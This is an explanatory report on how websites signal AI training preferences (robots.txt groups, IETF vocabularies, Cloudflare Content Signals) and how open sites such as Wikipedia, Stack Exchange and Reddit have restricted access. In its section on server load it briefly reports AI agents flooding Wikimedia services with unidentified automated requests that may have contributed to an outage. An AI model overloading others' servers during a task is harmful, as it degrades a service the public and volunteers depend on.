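The Google-Extended label avoids this problem for training, but it also covers grounding, in which Google supplies Gemini with web pages while it answers a question. A site therefore can't ask to be left out of training but still linked in Gemini's answers.

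Google introduced a separate control for the AI summaries in Search only under pressure from a regulator. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* reports that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had imposed a binding requirement by June 2026, as Google was launching a test version of the control. Google said it would offer the control worldwide. Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use* describes this as the first time a major regulator had forced Google to give publishers a formal say over AI features in search. Publishers still doubted how much the control would protect them when readers increasingly get their answers without clicking.

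The IETF points out that search engines use AI throughout the process that turns a crawled page into a search result. A ban on all AI processing would therefore interfere with ordinary search. A more useful rule would specify what the page may be used for, regardless of the software used.

### Archives and researchers

A site owner who can't specify which uses to allow can still block everyone, and this hurts people who have nothing to do with commercial AI. Lawenda found that among sites that opted out by naming crawlers, the share that blocked Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. AI developers use Common Crawl's archive, but so do researchers who study the web. Depending on the country, up to 7.2% of opt-outs consisted only of a block on CCBot.

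Some sites also block the Internet Archive, which runs the Wayback Machine. In August 2025 Reddit told The Verge that it would let the Wayback Machine archive only Reddit's home page, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archive. In January 2026 Nieman Lab counted 241 news sites that barred at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers. USA Today Co. owns most of those sites, so most of the refusals came from one company's decision, as with Shoptet.

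The publishers' concern is reasonable, since blocking GPTBot achieves little if OpenAI or anyone else can get the same article from an archive. But when publishers block archives too, the public may lose its only evidence that a newspaper has quietly rewritten an article. The 2024 audit relied on the Wayback Machine for eight years of robots.txt files and terms of service, and nobody could repeat it for sites that have since blocked the archive.

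A signal about use instead of access could ease this conflict, because a site could let the Wayback Machine copy its pages and still refuse training on them. But that would only satisfy publishers who trust AI developers to check for the refusal when they take pages from an archive, and Reddit's decision suggests that few publishers do.

### The IETF drafts

The IETF has been working on such a signal since early 2025. One draft defines the uses that a site can allow or refuse, and another defines where the site states its choices.

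The current definitions are in a September 2026 draft by Keller and Thomson (2026), *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*. It has three categories:

| Category | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AI training | `train-ai` | Using a page to change the learned parameters of a generative model |
| AI use | `ai-use` | Feeding a page to a generative model when the user did not supply it directly |
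| Search | `search` | Using a page in a service that mainly directs people to the original |

A site can set each category to yes or no, and any category it leaves out counts as unknown. The search category requires a link to the source and excludes generated summaries, so it would let an owner ask for links without summaries, which many publishers want. This category overrides the other two, so a search engine may train its own ranking models on a page marked `train-ai=n, search=y` if it uses those models only for search.

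The companion draft, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025), lets a site set different preferences for different paths:

```
User-Agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /samples/ train-ai=y
```

Here a crawler may fetch everything outside `/drafts/`, but only pages under `/samples/` are available for training. Pages under `/drafts/` carry no preference, because the draft applies preferences only to pages that a crawler may fetch. If someone obtains one of those pages another way, the file contains no refusal of training on it.

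The drafts don't solve the problem of delegated consent either. Keller and Thomson warn that a preference in robots.txt shows only that it came from a server, and that recipients should not assume they know whose preference it is. When two signals conflict, the refusal applies unless the recipient has another way to resolve the conflict. A hosting company's refusal in robots.txt therefore overrides, by default, a page author's permission in a header.

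The group has not agreed on the text and has missed its August 2026 target for a finished vocabulary. Keller and Thomson's December 2025 version listed reasons that could justify ignoring a preference, including research, education and preservation. One example was a heritage organisation that wanted to make old web collections easier to use. The September 2026 version drops the list and leaves the question open, so archives and universities can no longer cite that list in their support.

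### Content Signals and CC signals

In September 2025, without waiting for the IETF, Cloudflare introduced Content Signals, which adds a line such as `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no` to robots.txt. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* calls Content Signals a proprietary extension of robots.txt. Cloudflare also took its three categories (search, AI input and AI training) to the IETF in a draft, *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals* (Tremante and Romm, 2025). They are similar to the IETF's own categories.

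The definitions differ in ways an owner would hardly notice. Cloudflare's training category covers all AI models, while the IETF's covers only generative ones. Training a spam filter on a site's pages would therefore go against Cloudflare's `ai-train=no` but not the IETF's `train-ai=n`. Cloudflare's Content Signals has spread further in some places because a platform adopted it. It accounts for 81% of the Czech opt-outs in Lawenda's data and 75% of the Slovak ones.

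In June 2025, Creative Commons proposed CC signals, which would let the holder of a large collection permit AI use on the condition that the developer give credit, contribute to the collection, contribute to the wider commons, or make the resulting AI system open. Such conditions are closer to how many volunteers think about their work than a plain yes or no. However, credit is hard to give for training because developers can't trace most of a model's answers back to particular pages.

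Conditions also fit poorly into the IETF format. Its syntax allows extra parameters after a preference, but software must ignore any it doesn't recognise. If Creative Commons used a parameter to add "unless you give credit" to a refusal, a crawler without support for CC signals would treat it as an unconditional refusal.

### One robots.txt group for four companies

On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced support for a simpler signal. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, had submitted the specification to the IETF the same day. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces Kelley's example:

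```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line names a use, where robots.txt normally names a crawler. `Disallow: /` refuses training on the whole site, but the last line allows it on the press kit because the longer path takes precedence. Any participating developer's software looks for this group, whatever its crawler is called, so the textbook administrator who forgot to name ClaudeBot would no longer need to know that it exists.

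Kelley used a made-up crawler name because existing software can read it. Google's robots.txt parser, for example, discards lines it doesn't recognise, so it would ignore the IETF's `Content-Usage` until Google updated the parser. The trade-off is that existing robots.txt rules don't count. Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that a group for all crawlers, marked with an asterisk, never matches the new name. An owner whose site has blocked 20 AI crawlers since 2023 has still expressed no preference under this scheme until they add a group for that name.

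The four companies have made different commitments:

| Company | Start | What a refusal covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | February 1, 2027 | Training; grounding has a separate setting for each page |
| Google | Early 2027, as an intention | Training of future Gemini models, plus grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Training of foundation models |
| Anthropic | No date, though work has begun | Training |

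Microsoft's change involves three dates that are easy to confuse. On December 15, 2026, it opens a temporary grounding setting for sites that still rely on two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache. It starts to honour the new preferences on February 1, and the old tags stop working as AI opt-outs on March 1. Sasson points out that once Microsoft finds a new preference anywhere on a site, it ignores the old tags on every page, so an owner who converts a few pages first removes the protection from the rest.

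Google will treat the shared refusal as a block on Google-Extended, unless the site has a separate rule for that label. An owner who adds the three lines to avoid training will therefore also stop Gemini from grounding its answers in the site's content. Microsoft applies the same lines only to training. Neither company will change a site's place in its search results in response.

OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* says the signal is voluntary and will not replace the company's existing crawler controls. It doesn't explain what happens if a site allows GPTBot but refuses training through the new group. Until OpenAI clarifies this, site owners would be wise to make the two rules match.

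### Objections to the shared group

Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, notes that the proposal has no official standing. It is an individual draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and the IETF receives over 1,000 of them each year. The working group had not considered it when the companies announced their support. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, expects it could still become the de facto standard if enough sites adopt it. The working group, which spent almost two years negotiating definitions, would then have to work around a decision that four companies made without it.

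Cooper's more serious objection is that the new signal covers only training, while the industry has turned its attention to how models use pages to answer questions. Google and Microsoft run almost the entire search market, and they could have added a preference for search at the same time. In practice, a site that refuses training will stay in both companies' search results, so the missing search option doesn't hurt its listing. But owners still lack a shared way to accept links while refusing AI answers, and for many publishers this now matters more than training.

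Like any usage preference, the signal leaves crawlers free to fetch the pages, so the owner still pays for the traffic and can't tell from the server log whether a developer honoured it. Blocking a crawler at the server at least gives the owner a log entry to check. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, stresses that publishers would still depend on the companies to honour the signal.

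The new group also won't make it clearer who is refusing. Shoptet changed thousands of shops' files in about a month, and any platform could add these three lines just as quickly. A developer who finds them on a site won't be able to tell whether the owner wrote them, left them in place on purpose or has never opened the file.

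## What have volunteer and educational sites done?

The people who run Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and Reddit have had to decide how to respond to AI training, and have sometimes gone against the wishes of their contributors. Wikipedia has kept its free licence and charges only for better delivery of its content. Stack Exchange now attaches conditions to a data download that used to be open to everyone. Reddit sells its data to some AI companies and sues others.

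News reports tend to cover sites that have closed off some access, so the twelve sites below include several that rarely make such news, to give open sites equal weight. They range from arXiv, where scientists post papers, to Archive of Our Own (AO3), a fan fiction archive. In the licence column, BY means users must give credit, SA ("share-alike") means they must release adaptations under the same licence, and NC means they may not use the work commercially.

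| Site | Content licence | Position on AI training | Crawlers and bulk copying | Paid or negotiated access | Latest documented step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | CC BY-SA | Probably fair use | Free plan with limited updates | Wikimedia Enterprise | Court brief, October 2026 |
| Stack Exchange | CC BY-SA | Not from the free data dump | Login and pledge for the dump; limits on automated traffic | Data licensing | Traffic limits, December 2024 |
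| Reddit | No open licence | Only with Reddit's approval | Commercial bulk copying needs approval | Deals with Google and OpenAI | Second lawsuit, October 2025 |
| OpenStax | CC BY-NC-SA; CC BY on some books | Only with permission | | Commercial use by request | Change of licence, undated |
| AO3 | No open licence | | Asks CCBot to stay away | | robots.txt rule, December 2022 |
| OpenStreetMap | Open Database License | | | | |
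| arXiv | Each author chooses | | | | |
| wikiHow | CC BY-NC-SA | | | | |
| iFixit | CC BY-NC-SA | | | | |
| Khan Academy | CC BY-NC-SA | | | | |
| MIT OpenCourseWare | CC BY-NC-SA | | | | |
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | No open licence | | | | |

An empty cell means unchecked, not that the site has no policy. Seven of the rows therefore show only a long-standing licence.

Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and OpenStreetMap let anyone reuse their content commercially. Five sites use a noncommercial licence for most of their material. Reddit, AO3 and the Stanford Encyclopedia have never put their pages under an open licence, and arXiv lets each author choose a licence.

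The Organization for Transformative Works, the nonprofit that runs AO3, added a rule against Common Crawl's crawler in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The rule didn't withdraw any permission, because AO3's writers had never given the public a general right to copy their work.

### Wikipedia sells delivery

Wikipedia's volunteers hold the copyright in what they write and license it to everyone under CC BY-SA. The license already lets AI companies use the articles, as long as they give credit and release any adaptations under the same terms. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site, therefore can't sell them that permission.

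The foundation instead sells a service called Wikimedia Enterprise. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity* describes a free plan with limited data updates and a support portal. Paying customers can get daily snapshots, a live stream of edits and help from technical staff, and they can make far more requests. The foundation doesn't publish the prices. The service also covers Wikimedia's image library, its dictionary and Wikidata, a database of facts that software can read.

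Companies that pay for Wikipedia's text get the same text they could download for free, but they get it fresher and more reliably. The paid service may also move some traffic away from public servers that AI crawlers have strained. Other sites would struggle to copy this model. A live stream of Wikipedia is valuable because people edit the site all day. A publisher whose textbooks change every few years would find few buyers for one.

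### Wikimedia's brief in the New York Times case

On October 29, 2026, the foundation asked to file an amicus brief, a legal argument from someone outside the case, in the combined copyright lawsuits that the New York Times, other publishers and authors have brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. Judge Sidney Stein approved the filing of 56 such briefs on November 6, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The approval means only that the judge will consider them.

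The dispute turns on fair use, the American rule that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. Wikimedia's brief supports neither side. Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, sets out how it divides up what a chatbot company does:

| Activity | Wikimedia's argument | Side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a page from a website | Not a "use" under copyright law at all | OpenAI and Microsoft |
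| Training a model on the copy | Likely fair use | OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Fetching pages and reproducing them in answers | Likely not fair use | The publishers |

The foundation has an interest in both sides of this compromise. The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit* quotes a post in which the foundation argued that a very narrow version of fair use could hold back tools that help open projects. Wikipedia's editors already use AI to find vandalism and plagiarism, and the foundation builds its own machine-learning tools. But the foundation also warned that unlimited fair use could push publishers to close their sites. That would hurt Wikipedia, because its editors have to support articles with published sources.

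Drawing the line at retrieval is also practical, because software that fetches a page has its address and can credit it, which is rarely possible for what a model learned in training. Folha de S.Paulo's *Wikipédia defende meio-termo em disputa judicial entre New York Times e OpenAI* (2026) summarises the demand as requiring rightholders' authorisation when chatbots reproduce their material. For the Times, that would probably mean a paid deal. Wikipedia's licence already gives authorisation, provided the chatbot credits the article and keeps the copied text under CC BY-SA.

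This position has a drawback for Wikipedia's volunteers. A licence condition matters only where copyright law requires permission. If training is fair use, as the foundation has asked the court to find, developers in the United States can train on Wikipedia without giving credit or releasing anything under the same licence.

Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026), published three months before the brief, uses Wikipedia to reach the opposite conclusion. Copyhype argues that a court should weigh the gains from AI against what society loses when its sources of information weaken, and cites a New York Times report that AI companies use Wikipedia to "train its own competitors". Wikimedia attributes that harm to retrieval. This answer is only partly convincing because a model can explain what causes the tides from its training alone, and a reader satisfied with that explanation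 has no more reason to visit Wikipedia than one who got it through retrieval.

Rijo questions a different claim in the filing, that neither OpenAI nor the publishers had explored retrieval in depth. Other nonprofits disagree with Wikimedia and support one side or the other. Hendrix lists the American Library Association and the Association of Research Libraries among the supporters of OpenAI and Microsoft, and the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica and the writers' group PEN America among the supporters of the publishers.

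### Stack Exchange's data dumps

Stack Overflow is part of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites run by one company. Contributors license their posts under CC BY-SA 2.5, 3.0 or 4.0, depending on the date of the post. For years the company regularly uploaded all of these posts to the Internet Archive as a "data dump" that anyone could download.

Stack Overflow stopped publishing its data dumps in March 2023. DevClass, a news site for developers, reported that the chief technology officer, Jody Bailey, wanted to protect the data from misuse by companies building large language models. Many of the site's volunteer moderators went on strike that summer and added the return of the dumps to their demands. The company agreed in June to bring them back. In a statement that *The data dump diversion* (2023) reproduces, it promised "guardrails" for large AI companies but said it had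 no intention of restricting or charging community members or other responsible users. Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of Stack Overflow, welcomed this and called Creative Commons "part of our contract with the community", but also wanted an updated licence that addressed AI.

Stack Overflow also wanted AI developers to pay for its data. Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told Wired in 2023 that platforms whose data feeds language models "absolutely should be compensated" so that they could reinvest in their communities (quoted in *Reddit and Stack Overflow ask AI devs to pay for data*). The company reached a deal with OpenAI in May 2024. Some users edited or removed their posts in protest, then complained that the site reversed the changes and suspended their accounts, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow is Feeding Programmers' Answers To AI*. Contributors can do little about a reversal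 because they can't revoke the licence on a post once they have published it.

In July 2024 Stack Exchange stopped uploading its data dumps to the Internet Archive and moved them to its own site. To download one, users must now log in, open their profile settings and tick a box, separately for each site in the network. According to heise online's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*, users confirm that the file is for their own use and for projects that "do not include training a large language model". If they pass it on for such training, the company may refuse them future downloads.

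Archive Team's *Stack Exchange*, a page by a volunteer group that preserves websites, calls the new conditions incompatible with CC BY-SA. Version 4.0 of the licence gives this objection some support, because it allows reuse for any purpose and forbids anyone who shares the material from adding terms that restrict what the licence allows. But Abdul Aziz Barkat, a user commenting in *Timeline for Announcing a change to the data-dump process*, pointed out that the licence doesn't oblige anyone to distribute the material.

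The company seems to have written the pledge with this second point in mind. Its stated penalty for distributing the file for training is the loss of future downloads, which the company never had to offer. Breaking the pledge does not cancel the contributors' licence, and probably could not. The developer would still hold a licensed copy of the posts, although the company might argue that the developer had broken a promise.

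Stack Exchange added more limits in late 2024, slowing automated requests from Google's and Amazon's cloud services in October and high-volume scripts from any source in December. Stack Overflow's *Ongoing community data protection* (2024) defends this approach and says the restrictions should not harm academic research or communities protecting their work against a system failure.

*Save the data dump*, a contributor's appeal, argues that the company is protecting its revenue, not the community. The company's own products support much of that charge. *Stack Data Licensing* describes a paid service that covers more than 83 million questions and answers, which the company markets for model training as well as retrieval. According to *Stack Overflow is remaking itself into an AI data provider*, Chandrasekar has also described deals in which AI labs pay a blanket fee to train on public posts.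 The company evidently objects to training only when it is unpaid. The fees may well help keep the site running, but they don't protect a contributor who doesn't want to train anyone's model.

The pledge has not kept the data out of circulation either. Volunteers download the official files and republish them, and one such release, *Stack Exchange data dump*, runs to the end of March 2026. The volunteers have found false entries, which they call watermarks, in the official dump of June 2025, according to Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump (2025-12-31)* (2026). The company presumably planted them to recognise its data elsewhere, but researchers then have to remove the invented posts.

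A developer can take the volunteers' copy without promising Stack Overflow anything, so the checkbox mostly affects people who would have followed the rules anyway. It also protects little new material, because programmers have largely stopped posting. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports that monthly questions have fallen 99% since their 2014 peak, so copies already in circulation contain almost everything the site has to sell.

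### Reddit's deals and lawsuits

Reddit's users also own their posts but don't license them to the public. The user agreement gives Reddit a broad licence that it can pass on to others, so Reddit can sell permission to use the posts as well as delivery of them.

In its February 2024 filing to go public, Reddit put the total value of its data-licensing contracts at $203 million over two to three years. Google was one customer, and OpenAI signed a deal that May. ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* reports that the deals helped Reddit raise the money it needed for its stock market debut, where investors soon valued the company at close to $9 billion. Reddit says that commercial entities may not take content in bulk without its approval and "with no regard for user rights or privacy."

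In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic in a California court, alleging that Anthropic's crawlers had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Anthropic disputed the claims. In October 2025 Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three data-scraping businesses in New York. It accused the scraping businesses of getting around Google's defences to copy Reddit posts from Google's search results. Reddit said it had created a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that the post's content appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. Perplexity denied wrongdoing.

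Reddit's suit against Anthropic relied on breach of the user agreement and related claims, not on copyright infringement. In the United States, only a copyright owner or exclusive licensee can sue for infringement. Reddit neither owns the copyright in its users' posts nor holds an exclusive licence to them, so it has to rely on its control of the site.

Reddit also says its licences benefit users. In its complaint against Anthropic, it argued that licensed companies must remove posts that users have deleted, while a company that scrapes the site doesn't find out about the deletion. This helps when the text is stored in a database, but it does little about a model that has already trained on the post.

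### Did course publishers move to noncommercial licences?

OpenStax has moved to a more restrictive licence. An early post by Creative Commons reports that all OpenStax textbooks then carried CC BY, which permits any use with credit. OpenStax's *Commercial use under the Creative Commons License* now lists the licence as CC BY-NC-SA and requires anyone who wants to use a book commercially to ask permission. Another help page, *What is Creative Commons?*, still lists both licences, so some books may have kept the older one.

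The help pages don't give a reason for the change, but refer readers to a separate licensing update. OpenStax's explanation of how the two licences differ mentions commercial resale and the licensing of adapted works, not AI. OpenStax also prints a notice on its online pages that nobody may use the book to train large language models without its permission. The notice is separate from the licence change. It also appears beside a plain CC BY licence, in an introduction to intellectual property by the Michelson 20MM Foundation (2023), so OpenStax was refusing AI training on at least one book whose licence had no noncommercial condition.

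On a CC BY book, the notice goes beyond what the licence requires. UH Libraries' *Intellectual Property, Copyright, & AI* treats it as a request that teachers may choose to respect, and says they may still put a chapter into ChatGPT for a summary.

OpenStax gives some companies permission to use its books. In August 2024 it agreed with Google that people could find, search and refer to them within Gemini, according to Rice University's *OpenStax celebrates 25 years of transforming education*. AVDF, a charitable foundation, describes a similar arrangement with Microsoft for lesson-planning tools and notes that all the books remain free to read. OpenStax has thus welcomed retrieval by chosen partners while reserving training rights, which is nearly the reverse of what Wikimedia asked the court for. A textbook publisher that depends on grants may be glad to reach students through other companies'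 tools, whereas an encyclopedia loses readers when a chatbot repeats its articles.

Some educators would prefer not to depend on such partners. In *Copyright, licensing, and Open Source AI*, the FLOE Project imagines a shared set of AI tools for education that would run on everyday computers, under the community's control. It concedes that this would take a lot of money and expertise, which education systems are short of.

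Other publishers had adopted or accepted noncommercial licences before generative AI. CK-12, which makes free school textbooks, switched from CC BY-SA to CC BY-NC-SA because donors disliked companies profiting from its books. Some users had also asked for a licence compatible with MIT OpenCourseWare, as Tech & Learning's *Open source provider updates license* explains. Rebus Community (2019), which helps people publish open textbooks, stopped requiring CC BY three years before ChatGPT and began to accept noncommercial licences. It still required projects on its platform to allow adaptations, because it considers the freedom to revise and remix essential to open education.

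These choices were contentious even then. Burgess, Ernst and colleagues, who led four open-textbook organisations including Rebus, had jointly pledged to promote CC BY. One of their concerns was that teachers worry whether they may sell printed copies of an NC-licensed book at cost.

AI has revived the argument about how restrictive licences should be. Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, observes that people who object to AI training often want to tighten their licences first, perhaps by adding a noncommercial condition. In its *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* (2026), Creative Commons still advises people to choose the most flexible licence that suits the work, though it accepts that some situations call for more restrictions. The organisation acknowledges that it originally wrote this advice for reuse by people rather than machines. It kept the advice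 after reconsidering it, but says that licences alone can't solve the problems AI creates.

### Contributors own the text, platforms control access

Suppose the author of the tides article posts the same explanation on Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and Reddit. She owns the copyright in all three versions, but a developer who wants to train AI on her explanation faces a different situation on each site.

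An AI developer can copy a contributor's Wikipedia text for free under CC BY-SA or pay Wikimedia for a better feed. Stack Exchange posts carry the same licence, but the company controls the most convenient copy and asks for a promise about its use or a fee. Reddit posts have no public licence for the developer to rely on, so the developer would normally go to the company for access. All three platforms can negotiate over access without asking the contributor, and any fee goes to the platform.

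None of the three licences is exclusive, so the author can still publish the explanation on her own site and let anyone train on it, a power the platforms lack. But if she wants to keep her work out of AI models, she can't withdraw the CC BY-SA licence, and she can't exclude her posts from Reddit's deal with Google, except perhaps by deleting them before the next delivery.

Platforms have a reasonable claim to some of the money. Millions of answers that have been sorted, moderated and kept online for fifteen years are worth a lot to a developer, even though a single answer is worth almost nothing, and the platform paid for the servers and staff. But volunteers did much of the sorting and moderating. Chandrasekar's argument that fees let a company reinvest in its community would be stronger if contributors had some say in how the company spent them.

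Volunteers have influence mainly because they can stop working. The 2023 strike brought Stack Exchange's data dumps back within weeks, although the company restricted them again a year later. ABC News notes that Reddit hadn't tried to punish users who protested, and could hardly have done so when volunteer moderators run so much of the site. Volunteers have less influence over old posts, which the platform can keep selling after everyone has left.

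### Is the commons closing?

Fines Schlumberger (2026), in *L'enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l'IA*, argues that AI developers' demand for data is forcing the guardians of shared online resources to close what they had meant for everyone. Much of the article concerns the news sites that block the Internet Archive, now more than 340 in the United States. But it is the newspapers that are restricting access, and the archive itself remains open to readers. The New York Times had also blocked one of the archive's crawlers in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The article also cites Wikipedia, which has not adopted a more restrictive licence despite the pressure on its servers.

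The twelve sites don't show that sites of this kind are generally closing to AI developers either. Four are documented as having placed new limits on them since late 2022: Stack Exchange, Reddit, OpenStax and AO3. Wikipedia has kept its licence. The other seven are undocumented, so the total could be anywhere from four to eleven. Four of the five documented sites added limits, but the true share among sites of this kind is probably lower, because the documented cases are the ones most likely to have caused a public argument.

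A site's licence is a poor guide to how it has reacted to AI. Five of the twelve sites now bar commercial use in their licences, but four of them (wikiHow, iFixit, Khan Academy and MIT OpenCourseWare) did so before ChatGPT was released. Anyone reading only the 2026 licences could mistake these older limits on resale for a refusal of AI training.

The four sites that tightened their rules have mainly restricted free bulk copying. All four remain open to readers, and three have made agreements with AI companies. A student can still read every answer on Stack Overflow, but to download the collection from the company, she has to log in and promise not to train a language model on it.

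## Why are open sites restricting crawlers?

People who run open sites give five main reasons for restricting crawlers: crawlers overload their servers, AI answers take away readers, those answers don't credit the source, companies profit from unpaid work, and contributors object. The evidence is much better for some of these reasons than for others, and fixing one problem often does nothing to fix the rest.

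### Server load

Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) of the Wikimedia Foundation report in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that downloads of images and video from Wikimedia projects used 50% more bandwidth by April 2025 than in January 2024. They attribute most of the growth to programs that copy Wikimedia Commons, a library of 144 million free images and other files, to supply AI models.

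A crawler's request also tends to cost more to serve than a reader's. Wikimedia keeps copies of recently read pages in regional data centres, so when thousands of people open the same article, nearly all of them get a nearby copy. Crawlers request everything, including pages nobody has opened for months, and requests for those pages have to go to a core data centre, which costs more. Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that reached core data centres. If both figures describe the same visits, a bot's page view is about three and a half times as likely as a person's to reach the core.

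The extra load from crawlers matters most when human demand jumps. After former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Wikimedia's network traffic doubled, some of its connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. The network should have been able to handle the surge, but crawlers were already using some of its spare capacity.

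Smaller sites have far fewer resources to spare. In *Wiki.ros.org now even slower in Europe*, a user of a wiki about robotics software reports waiting 83 seconds for a page. Crawlers were requesting comparisons between old and new versions of every page, which take a lot of computing. They also kept changing their network addresses, so limiting requests from each address did little. Some companies sue over crawling, but Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) points out that lawsuits aren't practical for open-source projects.

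Identifying who runs these crawlers is harder. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, quotes Lavagetto on an "impersonators problem". Most traffic bearing the names of well-known AI companies' bots comes from other firms' cloud servers. A site's server can therefore stay just as busy after the site disallows GPTBot, even if OpenAI complies.

On October 5, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation published an investigation of traffic it attributed to OpenAI. The traffic came from agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Greig (2026) reports that they made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of data queries. Much of the traffic went to Commons and Wikidata.

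The foundation said the traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of Wikidata's query service in May. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that half of all outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

The incident is better evidence of the load from AI in general than of the load from training. The foundation described agents performing tasks, which an opt-out from training wouldn't obviously cover. It made the more basic request that AI companies' systems identify themselves, so that nonprofit sites can choose how to deal with them.

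Crawlers might also do less damage if they had a better way to get the files. The foundation offers Wikipedia's text as bulk downloads, which strain its servers much less than millions of separate page requests. But HaeB, a Signpost contributor, replied to Mueller and colleagues that Commons had offered no public bulk download of its media for over a decade. Mueller answered that crawlers also scrape text available in bulk, probably because their operators want one tool that works on every site. Both are probably right, so a bulk download of Commons would help developers willing to use it but wouldn't stop the others from scraping.

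In April 2025 the foundation asked automated downloaders of media files to stay below 25 megabits per second, or about 270 gigabytes a day. If the files on Commons averaged 3 megabytes (an illustrative figure), downloading them all at that rate would take more than four years. A limit like this protects the servers, but it also makes a full copy nearly impossible if no bulk download is available.

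### Lost readers

Between March and August 2025, people viewed about 8% fewer Wikipedia pages than in the same months of 2024. The Wikimedia Foundation blamed AI search summaries, among other causes, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. Wikipedia sells no advertising, so it doesn't directly lose revenue when visits fall. But the foundation worries that fewer visitors will mean fewer new volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

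These counts depend on telling people from bots, which is hard. A surge of apparent readers from Brazil in May 2025 turned out to be bots. The Signpost (2026) warns that bot filters always miss some, so the human audience is probably smaller than the charts show. It also cites an outside estimate that visits fell by 23% between 2022 and 2025. The writer doubts that AI summaries explain this and thinks younger people have moved from searching to scrolling.

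*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) tries to isolate the effect of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Google began showing them to American users by default in May 2024 but did not show them to users in Germany and France that year. The paper therefore compares search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German.

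| Average monthly search visits per article | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to April 2024 | 4,222 | 624 |
| May to December 2024 | 3,559 | 557 |
| Change | −15.7% | −10.8% |

The German column roughly shows what would have happened without the summaries. English articles kept 84.3% of their visits and German ones kept 89.2%, a ratio of 0.945, so English visits ended up about 5.5% lower than if they had followed the German pattern. A comparison with French articles gives 4.8%. The researchers estimate the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month, which would cost a site with advertising between $0.9 million and $3.1 million.

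AI Overviews took readers from Wikipedia, but German visits fell about two-thirds as much as English ones. Part of this shared decline may be seasonal, since the earlier period covers only winter and early spring. The effect on Americans was probably larger than the estimated 5%, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. The estimate rises to 16.5% when English articles are compared with Japanese ones over a shorter period, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat that figure only as support for the direction of the effect. The data end in 2024, before AI Overviews reached most of Europe.

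### Credit, money and contributors' wishes

Mueller and colleagues complain that companies have reused Wikimedia's content largely without sufficient credit, which the projects need to attract new participants. In November 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation asked AI developers to credit its contributors and use its paid service, according to PYMNTS's *Wikipedia Urges AI Companies to Stop Website Scraping*.

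Being cited doesn't necessarily bring readers, though. Wikipedia is among the sources that AI summaries cite most often, yet it lost search visits. Reddit seems to have done better. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention another team's finding that more people commented in Reddit communities after AI Overviews began. They suggest that Reddit gains more from a citation because its pages often rank low in the ordinary results, where Wikipedia was already near the top.

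The complaint about unpaid commercial use is mostly about fairness, at least on sites whose licences allow such use. *Mining the commons* objects that a few rich companies "convert volunteer labour into proprietary models worth billions". Any one site's contribution to a model's value is hard to measure. Reddit's licensing contracts suggest the sums can be large, but Reddit sells fresh conversation and a reliable feed as well as permission.

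Some sites restrict crawlers more out of fear of unpaid use than because they have evidence of it. Fines Schlumberger notes that none of the American news publishers blocking the Internet Archive has shown that an AI company trained on pages taken from the Wayback Machine. Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, calls their fears understandable but unfounded.

Contributors object to different things, and some object to the restrictions themselves. Stack Overflow users deleted their answers to protest the company's deal with OpenAI. The blog post *Wikipedia Turned on its Volunteers. Now it's Coming for its Workers* (2026) calls the Wikimedia Foundation's paid service a betrayal of Wikipedia's editors because it gives large AI companies privileged access.

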